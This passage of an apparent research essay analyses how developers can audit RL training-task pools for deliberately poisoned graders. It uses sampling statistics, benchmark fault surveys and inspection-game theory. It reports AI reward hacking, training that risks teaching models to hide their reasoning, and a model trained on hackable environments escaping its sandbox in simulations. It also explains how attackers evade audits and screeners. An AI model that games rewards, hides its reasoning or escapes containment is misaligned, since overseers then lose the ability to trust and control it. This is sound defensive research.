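An auditor whose team found 10 of 20 planted defects might plan to read 297 tasks, but a cautious one would read about 550. If the team planted 100 defects and found half, the range around 50% would narrow to between 40% and 60%. The team could plant the 100 defects over several audits, as long as the reviewers and the kinds of defect stayed much the same.

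The test also needs clean tasks as controls, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes such a test for AI-written scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. The reviewers were AI models, but the design would work equally well for people. Of the 47 defects that reached them, the models caught between 31 and 46. The best model also rejected the most clean changes, up to 40 of the 69, though most of its objections pointed to real weaknesses. In 44 of its 46 correct rejections, the model's stated reasons named the planted defect. An audit should count a poisoned task as recognised only when the reviewer identifies the planted defect, since a reviewer who rejects the task for a spelling mistake hasn't discovered the attack.

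Planting defects may also change the miss rate it is meant to measure. If the pool contained 200 poisoned tasks, a sample of 149 would include about three. Adding 20 planted ones raises the share of bad tasks in the queue from 2% to about 14%, and reviewers who meet problems more often will probably catch a larger share of them. That would improve the review, but the estimated miss rate applies only while the planting continues.

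The hardest part is choosing which defects to plant. A team that finds 15 of 20 planted defects has an estimated s of 75%, but it might have found all five examples of each of three kinds and none of the five examples of a fourth. The true rate for the fourth kind could then be close to zero, although missing all five is also compatible with a recognition rate of up to 52%. An auditor should therefore report the results for each kind separately and plant more examples of any kind that reviewers miss. The test gives no estimate for kinds of poison that nobody planted.

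## What do reviews of real environments find, and can they tell sabotage from error?

Reviewers of real task sets find faults in a few percent to more than half of the tasks they read, depending on how they chose the tasks and what they counted as a fault. Nearly all of these faults are probably accidental. That helps a saboteur, because reviewers can mistake a deliberately flawed grader for a careless error.

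### Faults in task sets that experts had already checked

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, the public task sets that developers use to compare models. Benchmark tasks have the same parts as training tasks.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of bug-fixing tasks from Python projects. According to *UTBoost* (2025), OpenAI had 93 professional developers check the tasks before it released the set. Three people independently read each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers read each one and found serious faults in 59.4%. Most often, the tests required a detail that the bug report never mentioned, such as a function's name.

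That rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI had picked suspicious tasks. But if the other 362 tasks were all flawless, about 16% of the set would still be faulty, even though three experts had read every task.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. Five engineers read each of the 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter and judged 249 to be broken, or 34% of the full set. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, went through all 731 and repaired or removed 480 (66%), though many of the repairs were small changes to the scripts that run the tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had an AI model attack 100 of the repaired tasks, and it still produced a wrong solution that passed the tests on 23 of them.

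Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, each of which had about three hours of human review before release, according to *Every benchmark is broken*. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found that 28 of them (31%) needed repair. In 43% of those, something outside the task, such as a software package, had changed since its release, so the original reviewers could not have seen the fault. Terminal-Bench (2026) credits users' reports for many of the repairs, but a private pool of training tasks has far fewer outside users to report faults.

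Some reviewers checked tasks that had not been singled out as suspicious. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a review of a small but truly random sample of agent environments, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) describes a manual check of every task in a new tool-use dataset. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) covers a sample of tasks on artificial websites. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues had three experts compare graders' verdicts on tool-use tasks with the rollouts.

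| Review | What people checked | Share faulty | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProbeAgent* | 20 random environments | 5% | A wrong expected answer |
| *ProbeAgent* | The same 20 | 30% | A wrong answer or an unclear output format |
| *τ-Emotion-Bench* | All 580 tasks | 17% | Anything that needed correcting before release |
| *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* | 720 sampled tasks | 12% | An impossible task marked as feasible |
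| Vaghasiya and colleagues | 496 rollouts | 18.5% | A verdict that the experts disagreed with |

The 5% is a single environment out of 20, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%.

### What developers say about their own environments

Developers publish much less about the environments they train on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most direct figure. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training.

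Reading tasks would not reveal every fault. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed about 8% of a model's written reasoning to the reward calculation, which risks teaching a model to hide its reasoning. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two other models. Anthropic traced it to misconfigurations in the software around the environments.

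Developers also review rollouts. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a safety report published with the model) has a section on the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the company used summarising software to review several hundred thousand training transcripts, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that model's system card. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two Chinese models, puts confirmed reward hacking below 2% of rollouts throughout training. Before training, an AI agent had tried to cheat in the environments over repeated rounds.

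Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, give the most detailed account, from a training run with 147 environments. Every one to three days they searched tens of thousands of rollouts for signs of trouble, such as many attempts with exactly the same score. They also reconstructed the three best attempts in each environment to see what the model had actually built. By the end they had made 305 fixes to 114 environment repositories. In 60 of these, the environment had shown the model some form of the correct answer, often in an error message. They first noticed many kinds of fault in rollouts rather than in the code.

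Practitioners describe similar problems. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, gives several examples. An imitation sales system returns out-of-date records, so the environment penalizes the model for sensible decisions. A customer-support environment rewards the model for marking a ticket "resolved" even if the customer still has the problem. In other environments, leftovers from one attempt affect the next. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many imitation websites are useless because people have AI write them and don't fix the bugs.

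### Which faults look like sabotage?

Many of these graders are too strict. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that, in a check of attempts that benchmarks had marked as failures, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. A saboteur could use a grader that is too strict, such as one that rejects secure code, but a grader that rewards bad work would teach bad behaviour more directly.

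The measured share of such lenient graders depends on the definition. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks, the tests for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece removed. Rajan counted a DeepSWE task only if an AI model could find a wrong solution that passed the tests in one or two attempts, and found 9 such tasks out of 112.

For training data, Rajan compared the behaviour of fixes that had passed the tests with that of the reference fixes. Of the fixes that passed, 6.9% were wrong in one public collection, 5.4% in R2E-Gym and 2.3% in a collection from Nvidia. AI models made the final judgements, without any human labels.

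A reviewer could easily mistake some of these for sabotage. One accepted fix removed security checks from the part of a program that issues login tokens. Another sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website, even though the setting was supposed to prevent that. There is no sign that anyone planted these faults, but someone who wanted a model to write insecure login code could have supplied the same tasks.

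Accidental faults can also do serious damage. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments that models had hacked or could hack. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The company's released models did not do this to the same degree. A developer should therefore remove such environments whatever their author intended, though intent still matters for deciding what else to remove.

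### How much does one bad grader prove?

Suppose 5% of tasks have an innocent fault that makes the grader reward wrong answers. A sample of 149 tasks will contain about seven of them, so a zero-acceptance plan would pass about one honest delivery in 2,000. Even at the 2.3% rate it would pass only 3%. Reviewers therefore have to decide which faults look deliberate, and Bayes' theorem shows how hard this is:

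odds of sabotage after seeing a feature = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of sabotaged tasks with that feature, divided by the share of innocently faulty tasks with it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody has put 200 poisoned tasks, all with lenient graders, into a pool of 10,000. A randomly drawn task is then poisoned with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 and innocently faulty with probability 0.05. Before the reviewer looks at the details, the odds that a lenient grader is sabotage rather than error are 1 to 250. The shares in the table are guesses for illustration.

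| What the reviewer sees | Share of sabotaged tasks | Share of innocent faults | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests check too little | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.4% |
| The gap lets insecure code pass | 50% | 5% | 10 | 4% |
| Any answer with a certain nonsense phrase gets full reward | 50% | 0.01% | 5,000 | 95% |

In this example, a reviewer who assumes that every ordinary lenient grader is a mistake will be right 99.6% of the time, but will miss every saboteur who writes one. Attackers can choose what their tasks look like, so a competent one would avoid anything as distinctive as a nonsense phrase in the grader.

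The number of faults doesn't help much in telling sabotage from error either. With 200 poisoned tasks on top of the innocent 5%, about 7% of the pool would be faulty, and the auditor would expect to find ten faults instead of seven. Finding exactly ten multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.5. Finding 15 multiplies them by nine, but only if the auditor knows that the innocent rate is 5% and not 7%. Few auditors could know that, because measured rates differ so much between task sets.

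Other tasks by the same author are more informative. Suppose a reviewer finds a grader that lets insecure code pass, which raises the probability of sabotage to 4%, and then finds three more by the same person. If each fault has a likelihood ratio of 10 and they are independent, the three further faults multiply the odds of sabotage by 1,000 and raise the probability to about 98%. But if the author copied one bad grader into all four tasks, the four faults count as one, and the probability stays at about 4%. The reviewer should check whether the faults share code before accusing anyone.

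AI reviewers may not solve this problem. Rajan cites an experiment in which an AI judge identified malicious code patches with only 55.4% accuracy. The human reviewers above were looking for errors, so their results do not show how well people can recognise intent.

### What to do after a find

Removing only the poisoned tasks that turn up in a sample does almost nothing to weaken an attack. If 200 of 10,000 tasks are poisoned, a random sample of 149 contains about three of them. Even if reviewers recognise all three, 197 remain, and the attack should work about as well as before. To get the number down to 50, reviewers would have to read three quarters of the pool and recognise every poisoned task they read. If they recognised only half, reading the entire pool once would still leave 100.

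Finding a poisoned task is much more useful if reviewers then check its author's other work. In the table below, one contractor wrote 400 of the tasks, including all 200 poisoned ones, and the first audit has found at least one of those 200.

| Response | Further tasks to read | Poisoned tasks left (s = 1) | Poisoned tasks left (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only what the audit found | 0 | 197 | 198 |
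| Read 1,000 more random tasks | 1,000 | 177 | 188 |
| Read the rest of the contractor's tasks | about 394 | 0 | about 100 |
| Remove all the contractor's tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer removes all of the contractor's tasks, it loses 200 good ones, or 2% of the pool, which seems a small loss when sabotage is likely. Removing them all would be excessive for an ordinary lenient grader, where the probability of sabotage was 0.4%. It makes more sense then to read ten or twenty related tasks first.

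This works less well if several people took part. If four contractors each planted 50 poisoned tasks, the 149-task sample would miss any given contractor 47% of the time, even with perfect reviewers. Removing all the work of the contractors who were caught would leave 94 poisoned tasks on average. After a confirmed find, the developer should enlarge the sample to include tasks by every author. If 100 contractors wrote 100 tasks each, reading five by each would take 500 reviews. A contractor who poisoned half of their tasks would escape 3% of the time with perfect reviewers, and 24% of the time if reviewers recognized only half of the poisoned tasks they read.

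Tasks can be linked by a shared template, grader or copied file as well as by author. Searching the pool for the same code may find related tasks that the records don't connect. The developer also needs to check the supplier's earlier tasks, because rejecting the current delivery and imposing any penalty the contract allows would still leave those tasks in the pool.

A suspicious task is usually better discarded than repaired, because it may have other faults that the reviewer missed. Zarov and colleagues removed the project history from a set of coding tasks because it contained the correct fixes. In a later check, 24 of 66 attempts downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub instead. These attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The second route was left open by accident in this case, but someone who poisoned a task could leave one on purpose.

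If training has already started, the developer may have to go back to an earlier copy of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, then changed the environments and resumed from a copy that had not yet learned the behaviour. After sabotage, the safe copy is one from before the model first trained on any task by the suspected author. That copy could be weeks older, and the developer can identify it only with records of who wrote each task and when the model trained on it.

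## How should the sample be drawn if the attacker knows the rule?

An attacker who knows how the auditor samples can choose how many tasks to poison, how obvious to make the poison, and where in the pool to put the poisoned tasks. The auditor should therefore judge a sampling plan by the attack it handles worst, and draw the tasks at random after the supplier has delivered them. Audits can also deter attackers, but only those who would lose enough by being caught.

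### A few gross defects or many slight ones

Nuclear inspectors plan for a thief who knows their methods. He can empty a few containers, which any instrument would detect if the inspectors sampled one of them. Or he can take a little material from each of many containers. The inspectors will then sample some of those containers, but may mistake the missing material for measurement error.

Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, explain how the IAEA allows for both. Inspectors still have to draw a defective container and recognise it, but the recognition rate s now depends on how thinly the thief spreads the theft. Suppose he needs an amount M and takes equal parts of it from D containers that should each hold x. The missing share of each is u = M/(xD). Inspectors raise the alarm if a reading falls below the declared content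 by more than three times the instrument's typical relative error, δ. This gives

s = 1 − Φ((3δ − u) / ((1 − u)δ))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed error is less than z standard deviations above its average. With a typical error of 5%, inspectors will almost certainly notice that a container has lost 30% of its content, but they have only about a 9% chance of noticing a loss of 9%.

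The IAEA calculates P for many values of D and reports the lowest, on the assumption that the thief has done the same calculation.

### Splitting a theft between two strata

Bevill and colleagues give an example, with invented but realistic figures, of an enrichment plant that holds three groups, or strata, of uranium cylinders. Inspectors measure 29 of the 700 depleted uranium cylinders, 44 of the 500 enriched and 64 of the 600 natural, mostly with coarse instruments. A thief wants enough for one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, the amount the IAEA uses to judge whether a theft matters. He can take it all from one stratum or combine parts from several.

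The probabilities in this table are the paper's, and the descriptions of the thefts follow from its formulas.

| Source of the uranium | Least detectable way to take it | P |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted only | About 0.5% from each of the 700 cylinders | 15.5% |
| Natural only | About 9% from each of some 14 cylinders | 13.2% |
| Enriched and depleted | Nearly all of one enriched cylinder, plus about 0.3% from each of some 240 depleted ones | 11.2% |

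The least detectable theft uses both tactics at once. One enriched cylinder provides 80% of what the thief needs. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500, so they have an 8.8% chance of drawing the one he emptied. A second enriched cylinder would nearly double that risk. He takes the remaining 20% from the depleted stratum instead, in amounts so small that the inspectors have only a 2.6% chance of noticing. Together, this gives

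P = 1 − (1 − 0.088)(1 − 0.026) = 11.2%

An inspector who calculated P separately for each stratum would have reported a worst case of 13.2%, for the natural stratum. The best combined theft takes nothing from that stratum, even though it has the lowest P of the three. In a second example, with four strata of plutonium, the detection probability is at least 90.8% for a theft from any single stratum, but a thief who combines strata can reduce it to 84.6%.

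### Strong poison and weak poison

A saboteur may face a similar choice between a few blatant tasks and many subtle ones. The table below uses the earlier pool of 10,000 tasks and a sample of 297, which gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of 200 poisoned tasks when s = 0.5. For illustration, it assumes that all four attacks would affect the model equally.

| Poisoned tasks (D) | Recognition rate (s) | Expected number recognised | P |
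|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 44% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 77% |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 45% |

P depends almost entirely on s × D × n/N, the expected number of poisoned tasks that reviewers recognise. For a given sample, the attacker therefore wants s × D to be as small as possible. An auditor who considered only the second row would report P as 95%, but an attacker who could choose any of these four rows could reduce it to 44%.

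Nobody has measured how the strength of a poisoned task relates to its visibility. Very weak poison may not work at all, however many tasks contain it, but strong poison is not necessarily easy to see. A thief at the uranium plant gains exactly the material that the instruments measure as missing, whereas a model learns from rewards while the reviewer reads files, so a training task could have a large effect on the model and look ordinary. An auditor can still plant defects of varying subtlety to estimate s for each kind, calculate P for several combinations of s and D, and report the lowest P.

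Sampling more tasks helps catch rare, obvious poison, but common, subtle poison calls for closer reading. A task auditor could combine the two, as IAEA inspectors do by taking many quick measurements and a few precise ones. Suppose a quick reading takes 10 minutes, a thorough one takes an hour, and the team has 50 hours. One possible attack uses 100 obvious poisoned tasks, which reviewers recognise 80% of the time in a quick reading and always in a thorough one. Another uses 1,000 subtle poisoned tasks, which reviewers never recognise in a quick reading and recognise 30% of the time in a thorough one.

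| Use of 50 hours | P, 100 obvious tasks | P, 1,000 subtle tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 quick readings | 91% | 0% |
| 50 thorough readings | 40% | 78% |
| 150 quick and 25 thorough readings | 77% | 53% |

The mixed plan is never the best of the three against a particular attack, but it has the highest worst case.

### Dividing the sample among strata

An attacker who can choose where to put poisoned tasks will prefer the stratum where each one is least likely to be both drawn and recognised. That probability is the recognition rate, s, times the share of the stratum that the auditor reads. Suppose the pool has 5,000 coding tasks, 3,000 web tasks and 2,000 mathematics tasks, with recognition rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The auditor can read 300 tasks, and the attacker puts 200 poisoned tasks in one stratum.

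| Tasks read (coding, web, mathematics) | P if coding | P if web | P if mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 90, 60 (the same share of each) | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| 300, 0, 0 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 209, 63, 28 | 88% | 88% | 89% |

Under the last plan, the share read in each stratum is inversely proportional to s, so the attacker gains almost nothing by choosing one stratum over another. He also gains nothing by splitting the poison between strata, since each poisoned task adds about the same risk in any of them. The uranium thief gained from splitting because emptying a cylinder completely is no riskier than emptying half of it.

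A developer may have good reasons to distrust one supplier and read more of its tasks. But the second row shows the effect of taking all the extra reviews from elsewhere. An attacker who knows which suppliers the developer trusts would try to submit poisoned tasks through one of them.

The attacker may also influence the size of a stratum. Dresher warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) that an inspected party might tamper with the population to make detection less likely. A supplier could do this by adding clean tasks to a delivery, which lowers the chance of detection if the auditor reads a fixed number of tasks from each delivery but not if it reads a fixed percentage.

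### Why the draw has to be random

Knowing the sampling rate helps an attacker much less than knowing which tasks the auditor will read. An attacker who can predict the sample can poison only tasks outside it. The auditor could then read 9,700 of 10,000 tasks and find nothing, even if 200 of the remaining 300 were poisoned.

Choosing whole strata at random also protects against an attacker who knows the rule. Suppose a pool has ten strata, the team has time to read two of them completely, and the attacker puts all his poison in one. If he knows that the team always reads the same two, he can use one of the other eight and never be caught. If the team picks two at random, it catches him 20% of the time whichever stratum he chooses. No rule can guarantee more, because the ten strata's chances of selection add up to 2, so at least one stratum has a chance of 20% or less.

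Ferguson and Melolidakis describe the same problem in *On the Inspection Game*, with a smuggler who has to act on one of several days and a customs inspector who can inspect on only some of them. With two inspections in ten days, the inspector's best chance of catching the smuggler is again 20%.

As with the environments discussed earlier, reading a few tasks from each of the ten strata is usually better than reading every task in two of them. But a developer may have to limit its reading to two strata if, for example, each delivery needs a different specialist and the developer can hire only two.

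The sample has to be drawn after the supplier hands over the final version of the tasks. Otherwise the supplier could learn which tasks were selected and clean up only those. In AFTune, too, the client chooses what to check only after the cloud company has sent its fingerprints. Choosing tasks by hand is risky even if the selection doesn't leak, because a reviewer who tends to pick short or recent tasks is partly predictable.

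The developer should calculate P as if the attacker knew its sampling rates. Former employees and long-standing suppliers will probably learn them anyway, and Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) argue in *Audit Games* that an audit, like a cipher, should still work when outsiders know the method. Details of what reviewers look for may still be worth keeping private, since an attacker who lacks them may choose a kind of poison that reviewers recognise. But the developer has a reason to disclose the sampling rates, because a supplier cannot be deterred by a risk it doesn't know about.

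### When cheating stops paying

Game theorists study such situations as inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from its start in arms control in the 1960s to its later use in accounting, insurance and pollution. Inspection games differ from ordinary statistical testing because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it has done.

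*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simple inspection game for a country that has signed a disarmament treaty. The game has three outcomes when applied to a task supplier.

| Outcome | Developer's payoff | Supplier's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier delivers clean tasks | 0 | 0 |
| The supplier delivers poisoned tasks and the audit catches them | −a | −F |
| The supplier delivers poisoned tasks and the audit misses them | −c | g |

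Here g is the supplier's gain from a successful attack, such as a payment from a third party, and F is what it loses if the audit catches it. The developer's loss is larger when the audit misses the poison, so c is greater than a. A supplier that cheats can expect to gain

(1 − P)g − PF

Honesty pays 0, so cheating stops paying when this is negative. Rearranging gives

P > g / (g + F)

Suppose a successful attack is worth $1 million to the supplier and getting caught would cost it $4 million. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. With 200 poisoned tasks in a pool of 10,000 and s = 0.5, the developer has to read about 22 tasks to reach it, compared with 297 for a 95% chance of detection. If getting caught would cost the supplier $1 million, the threshold is 50% and the developer has to read 69 tasks. If it would cost $250,000, the threshold is 80% and the developer has to read 160.

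Deterrence can therefore require far less reading than reliable detection. However, an audit with a 20% detection probability would miss four out of five attacks by anyone it failed to deter. The audit also has to reach 20% against the attack the supplier would choose. If the supplier poisoned only 20 tasks and the recognition rate stayed the same, the number of tasks to read would rise from 22 to about 222.

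False accusations make deterrence harder, because they punish honest suppliers too. In Avenhaus's second model, an honest party faces a false alarm with probability α, at a cost of h. Honesty then pays −αh instead of 0, and the condition becomes

P > (g + αh) / (g + F)

If one honest delivery in ten leads to a false accusation that costs the supplier $1 million, the threshold in the example rises from 20% to 22%. It would rise further if reviewers treated every carelessly written grader as sabotage. This is another reason for a developer to investigate before penalizing anyone.

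### Larger gains need more auditing

Some tasks may be worth more to a saboteur than others. Suppose he could gain $3 million from poisoning a coding delivery and $1 million from poisoning a mathematics delivery, and would lose $4 million if an audit caught him. To deter him, the audit would need about a 43% chance of catching him in the coding delivery and a 20% chance in the mathematics delivery. The developer may not have enough reviewers to meet both thresholds.

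In that case, it should make the two targets equally attractive. Let u be what the attacker can expect to gain from either. The required detection probability for a target worth g is then

P = (g − u) / (g + F)

If the two probabilities can add up to only 50%, the solution is 37.5% for coding and 12.5% for mathematics, which gives the attacker an expected gain of $375,000 from either. If the developer had split them equally, at 25% each, the attacker would have chosen the coding delivery, for an expected gain of $1.25 million.

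Blocki and colleagues solve a more general version of this problem. In their main example, a hospital checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital decides how often to audit each kind of access and how severely to punish violations. Harsher punishment deters more people, but employees who work in fear may be less productive. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) adds auditors who can each check only some of the targets. Task reviewers have similar limits, since someone who can check a proof may be unable to check a web server.

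Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, apply the same principle to people who claim welfare benefits or apply for loans. The auditor sets the audit rate for each kind of claim so that no false claim is much more attractive than the others. They also consider claimants who, when indifferent between several responses, choose the one that is worst for the auditor. Under their assumptions, adjusting the audit rates after seeing the claims is no better than fixing them beforehand. But they assume there are too many claimants for any one of them to affect the overall pattern, an assumption that may not hold for a developer with eight suppliers.

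### Announcing the audit rate

Suppose a developer audits often enough that no supplier cheats. The audits then find nothing, so a manager may cut them back to save money, and cheating becomes profitable again. When neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the usual solution of this game is therefore for the developer to audit sometimes and the supplier to cheat sometimes.

Avenhaus calculates this balance for ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. If a ticket costs f and the fine is b, inspectors should check a share f/b of passengers. This is the same threshold as before, since a passenger without a ticket saves f if unchecked and loses b − f if checked. With a €3 ticket and a €60 fine, inspectors would check 5% of passengers. If each check costs €1.20, 2% of passengers travel without a ticket at this balance, which is just enough for the fines to pay for the checks.

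The real inspectors in Munich brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare-dodgers recognised them and got away in time, so the checks were not really random.

An inspector does better if he can make a binding announcement of his inspection rate. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noted that the inspector can announce his rate openly, whereas the other side has already promised to obey the rules and can hardly threaten to break them. If the inspector commits to a rate slightly above the threshold, the other side's best response is to comply.

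von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows that the inspector can use the same inspection probability as in the game without an announcement. The inspected party expects the same payoff in both cases, but the inspector gains because it now complies instead of sometimes cheating.

For a developer, this means telling suppliers what share of deliveries it will audit and keeping to that share even after years of clean results. Suppliers who can see which deliveries are audited would probably notice if the developer audited fewer than it announced. For example, a developer that really audited half of all deliveries at random would have only a 0.1% chance of skipping ten in a row.

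### Attackers who watch earlier audits

Suppose a supplier makes ten deliveries and the developer has promised to audit exactly two, chosen at random. An audit always recognises a poisoned delivery, and a supplier that is caught loses four times what it would gain from an undetected poisoning (F = 4g). If the supplier cannot see which deliveries the developer audits, poisoning one delivery carries a 20% risk of getting caught and has an expected gain of zero.

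If the supplier can see the audits, it can wait until the developer has used both and then cheat without risk. This works 80% of the time, when neither audit falls on the last delivery. In the other 20%, the supplier knows that the last delivery will be audited and delivers clean tasks. Its expected gain is 0.8g, and the developer never catches it.

Dresher studied this kind of game for arms control, and von Stengel gives a general solution. The inspector should save inspections for later more often than a simple random draw would, because unused inspections keep the threat alive. With T deliveries and k audits, the supplier's expected gain under the inspector's best plan is

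g × C(T−1, k) / [C(T, 0)(F/g)^k + C(T, 1)(F/g)^(k−1) + … + C(T, k)]

In the example, this is 36g/(16 + 40 + 45), or 0.36g. The developer audits the first delivery with a probability of 13% instead of 20%, and gradually raises that probability as long as both audits are still available. This schedule cuts the supplier's expected gain from cheating by more than half, but the gain is still positive.

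A better solution is for the developer to drop the fixed number of audits and give each delivery an independent 20% chance of being audited. Past audits then don't help the supplier predict the next one.

| How the developer chooses | Expected gain if the supplier sees no audits | Expected gain if it sees every audit |
|---|---|---|
| Two of ten deliveries, by simple random draw | 0 | 0.8g |
| Exactly two audits, using the best plan against a supplier that sees them | Not calculated | 0.36g |
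| A separate 20% chance for each delivery | 0 | 0 |

The separate draws require the same number of audits on average but make the workload less predictable. There is a 32% chance of more than two audits in ten deliveries and an 11% chance of none. Von Stengel mentions, as a possible extension of his model, a similar arrangement in which a treaty would fix the overall frequency of inspections and a public random device would choose when they happen.

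In his model, the inspector's best plan also doesn't depend on how many violations the other side intends to commit, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. This helps a developer, which doesn't know whether the deliveries it didn't check contained poison.

Unlike an arms inspector, who has to visit the site, a developer can read its own copy of the tasks without telling the supplier. Complaints about faults would still reveal some of what the developer has read, but it could hold them until the next delivery has arrived.

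### Attackers with little to lose

Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined the possibility that the risk of detection alone would not deter a country from breaking a treaty, and that the country would also have to fear consequences that outweigh its gains. He distinguished measures that only restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement from those that go further.

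Deleting poisoned tasks is similar to the first kind of measure. It prevents the attack from succeeding but leaves the attacker no worse off than if he had never tried, so F = 0 and the threshold g/(g + F) is 100%. The threshold is also high when the gain is large compared with any penalty the developer could enforce. If a backdoor is worth $100 million to a foreign government and the supplier would lose $4 million, cheating pays unless P exceeds 96%. A contractor who has already disappeared, or who works under a false name, may lose nothing.

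Making the attempt expensive can help even without a penalty. If preparing the attack costs k whether or not it succeeds, cheating stops paying when

P > (g − k) / (g + F)

With F = 0 and a preparation cost of 10% of the gain, the threshold is 90%. The preparation cost, k, would be higher if, for instance, the attacker had to establish a new company with a good record before each attempt.

Seeing earlier audits makes no difference to the attacker when F = 0, because a failed attempt leaves the attacker no worse off than staying honest. In the example with ten deliveries, the supplier's expected gain is 0.8g whether or not it can see the audits.

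If no available penalty deters an attacker, the developer has to rely on detection. It should then choose its sample size by the worst-case P instead of the deterrence threshold, and allow for repeated attempts. If each attack has a 95% chance of detection, an attacker who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the auditors. Holding that chance to 5% requires a detection probability of about 99.7% per audit. With 200 poisoned tasks in a pool of 10,000 and s = 0.5, the developer would have to read about 590 tasks per audit, roughly twice as many as for a single attempt. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they are not if reviewers cannot recognise the attacker's kind of poison, because then the first attempt will succeed.

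## How far can automated screening stretch the reviewers?

A developer with 100,000 tasks can have a program or an AI model check all of them and send only the suspicious ones to people. If this screener flags even half of the poisoned tasks, reviewers will find far more of them than in a random sample of the same size. But an attacker who can test tasks against the screener will submit only those that pass. The developer can then catch them only by randomly sampling the tasks that the screener did not flag.

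### Two ways to reach a reviewer

Suppose the screener flags a poisoned task with probability h, its hit rate, and a clean task with probability f, its false alarm rate. Reviewers read every task it flags, plus a random share r of the tasks it passes.

A poisoned task can reach a reviewer in two ways. The screener may flag it, which has probability h. Or the screener may pass it, with probability 1 − h, and the random sample may then include it, with probability r. In both cases the reviewer recognises it with probability s, so

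chance of catching a given poisoned task = s × [h + (1 − h)r]

If the screener and the reviewers miss each poisoned task independently of the others,

P ≈ 1 − (1 − s[h + (1 − h)r])^D

With h = 0, the first formula becomes s × r, which is an ordinary spot check of a share r of the pool.

Most of the flagged tasks will be false alarms. With N = 100,000, D = 200 and f = 1%, the screener flags 998 clean tasks. If h = 0.5, it also flags 100 poisoned ones. With s = 0.5, reviewers who read all 1,098 can expect to recognise about 50 poisoned tasks. If they read a random sample of the same size, they can expect to recognise about one, with a one-in-three chance of recognising none.

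If the attacker has tested his tasks on the screener and submits only those that pass, h = 0. The 998 false alarms remain, but all 200 poisoned tasks are among the 99,002 that nobody would otherwise read. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, people have to read 2,944 of those tasks, or just under 3%. Without a screener they would have to read 2,974, so against this attacker the screener saves 30 readings but adds 998 for the false alarms.

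| Share of passed tasks that people read (r) | Total tasks read | P if h = 0.5 | P if h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0% |
| 1% | about 2,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 3% | about 4,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

The developer should choose r from the right-hand column, because the attacker has some control over h. Even a high hit rate may not stop him. If a screener flags 90% of his drafts, he needs about ten for each task that passes, or 2,000 for 200 tasks. Guo and colleagues strengthened their attack in a similar way, by generating candidate tasks, trying them on several open models and keeping the 200 that looked most effective. Keeping the screener private makes it harder to test drafts against it, although a supplier learns something about it from every task the developer rejects.

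Screeners, like reviewers, can have blind spots. If the screener nearly always flags some kinds of poison and never flags others, and the 50% hit rate is the average, then P against an attacker who uses only one kind is 50% with no random share and about 98% with r = 3%.

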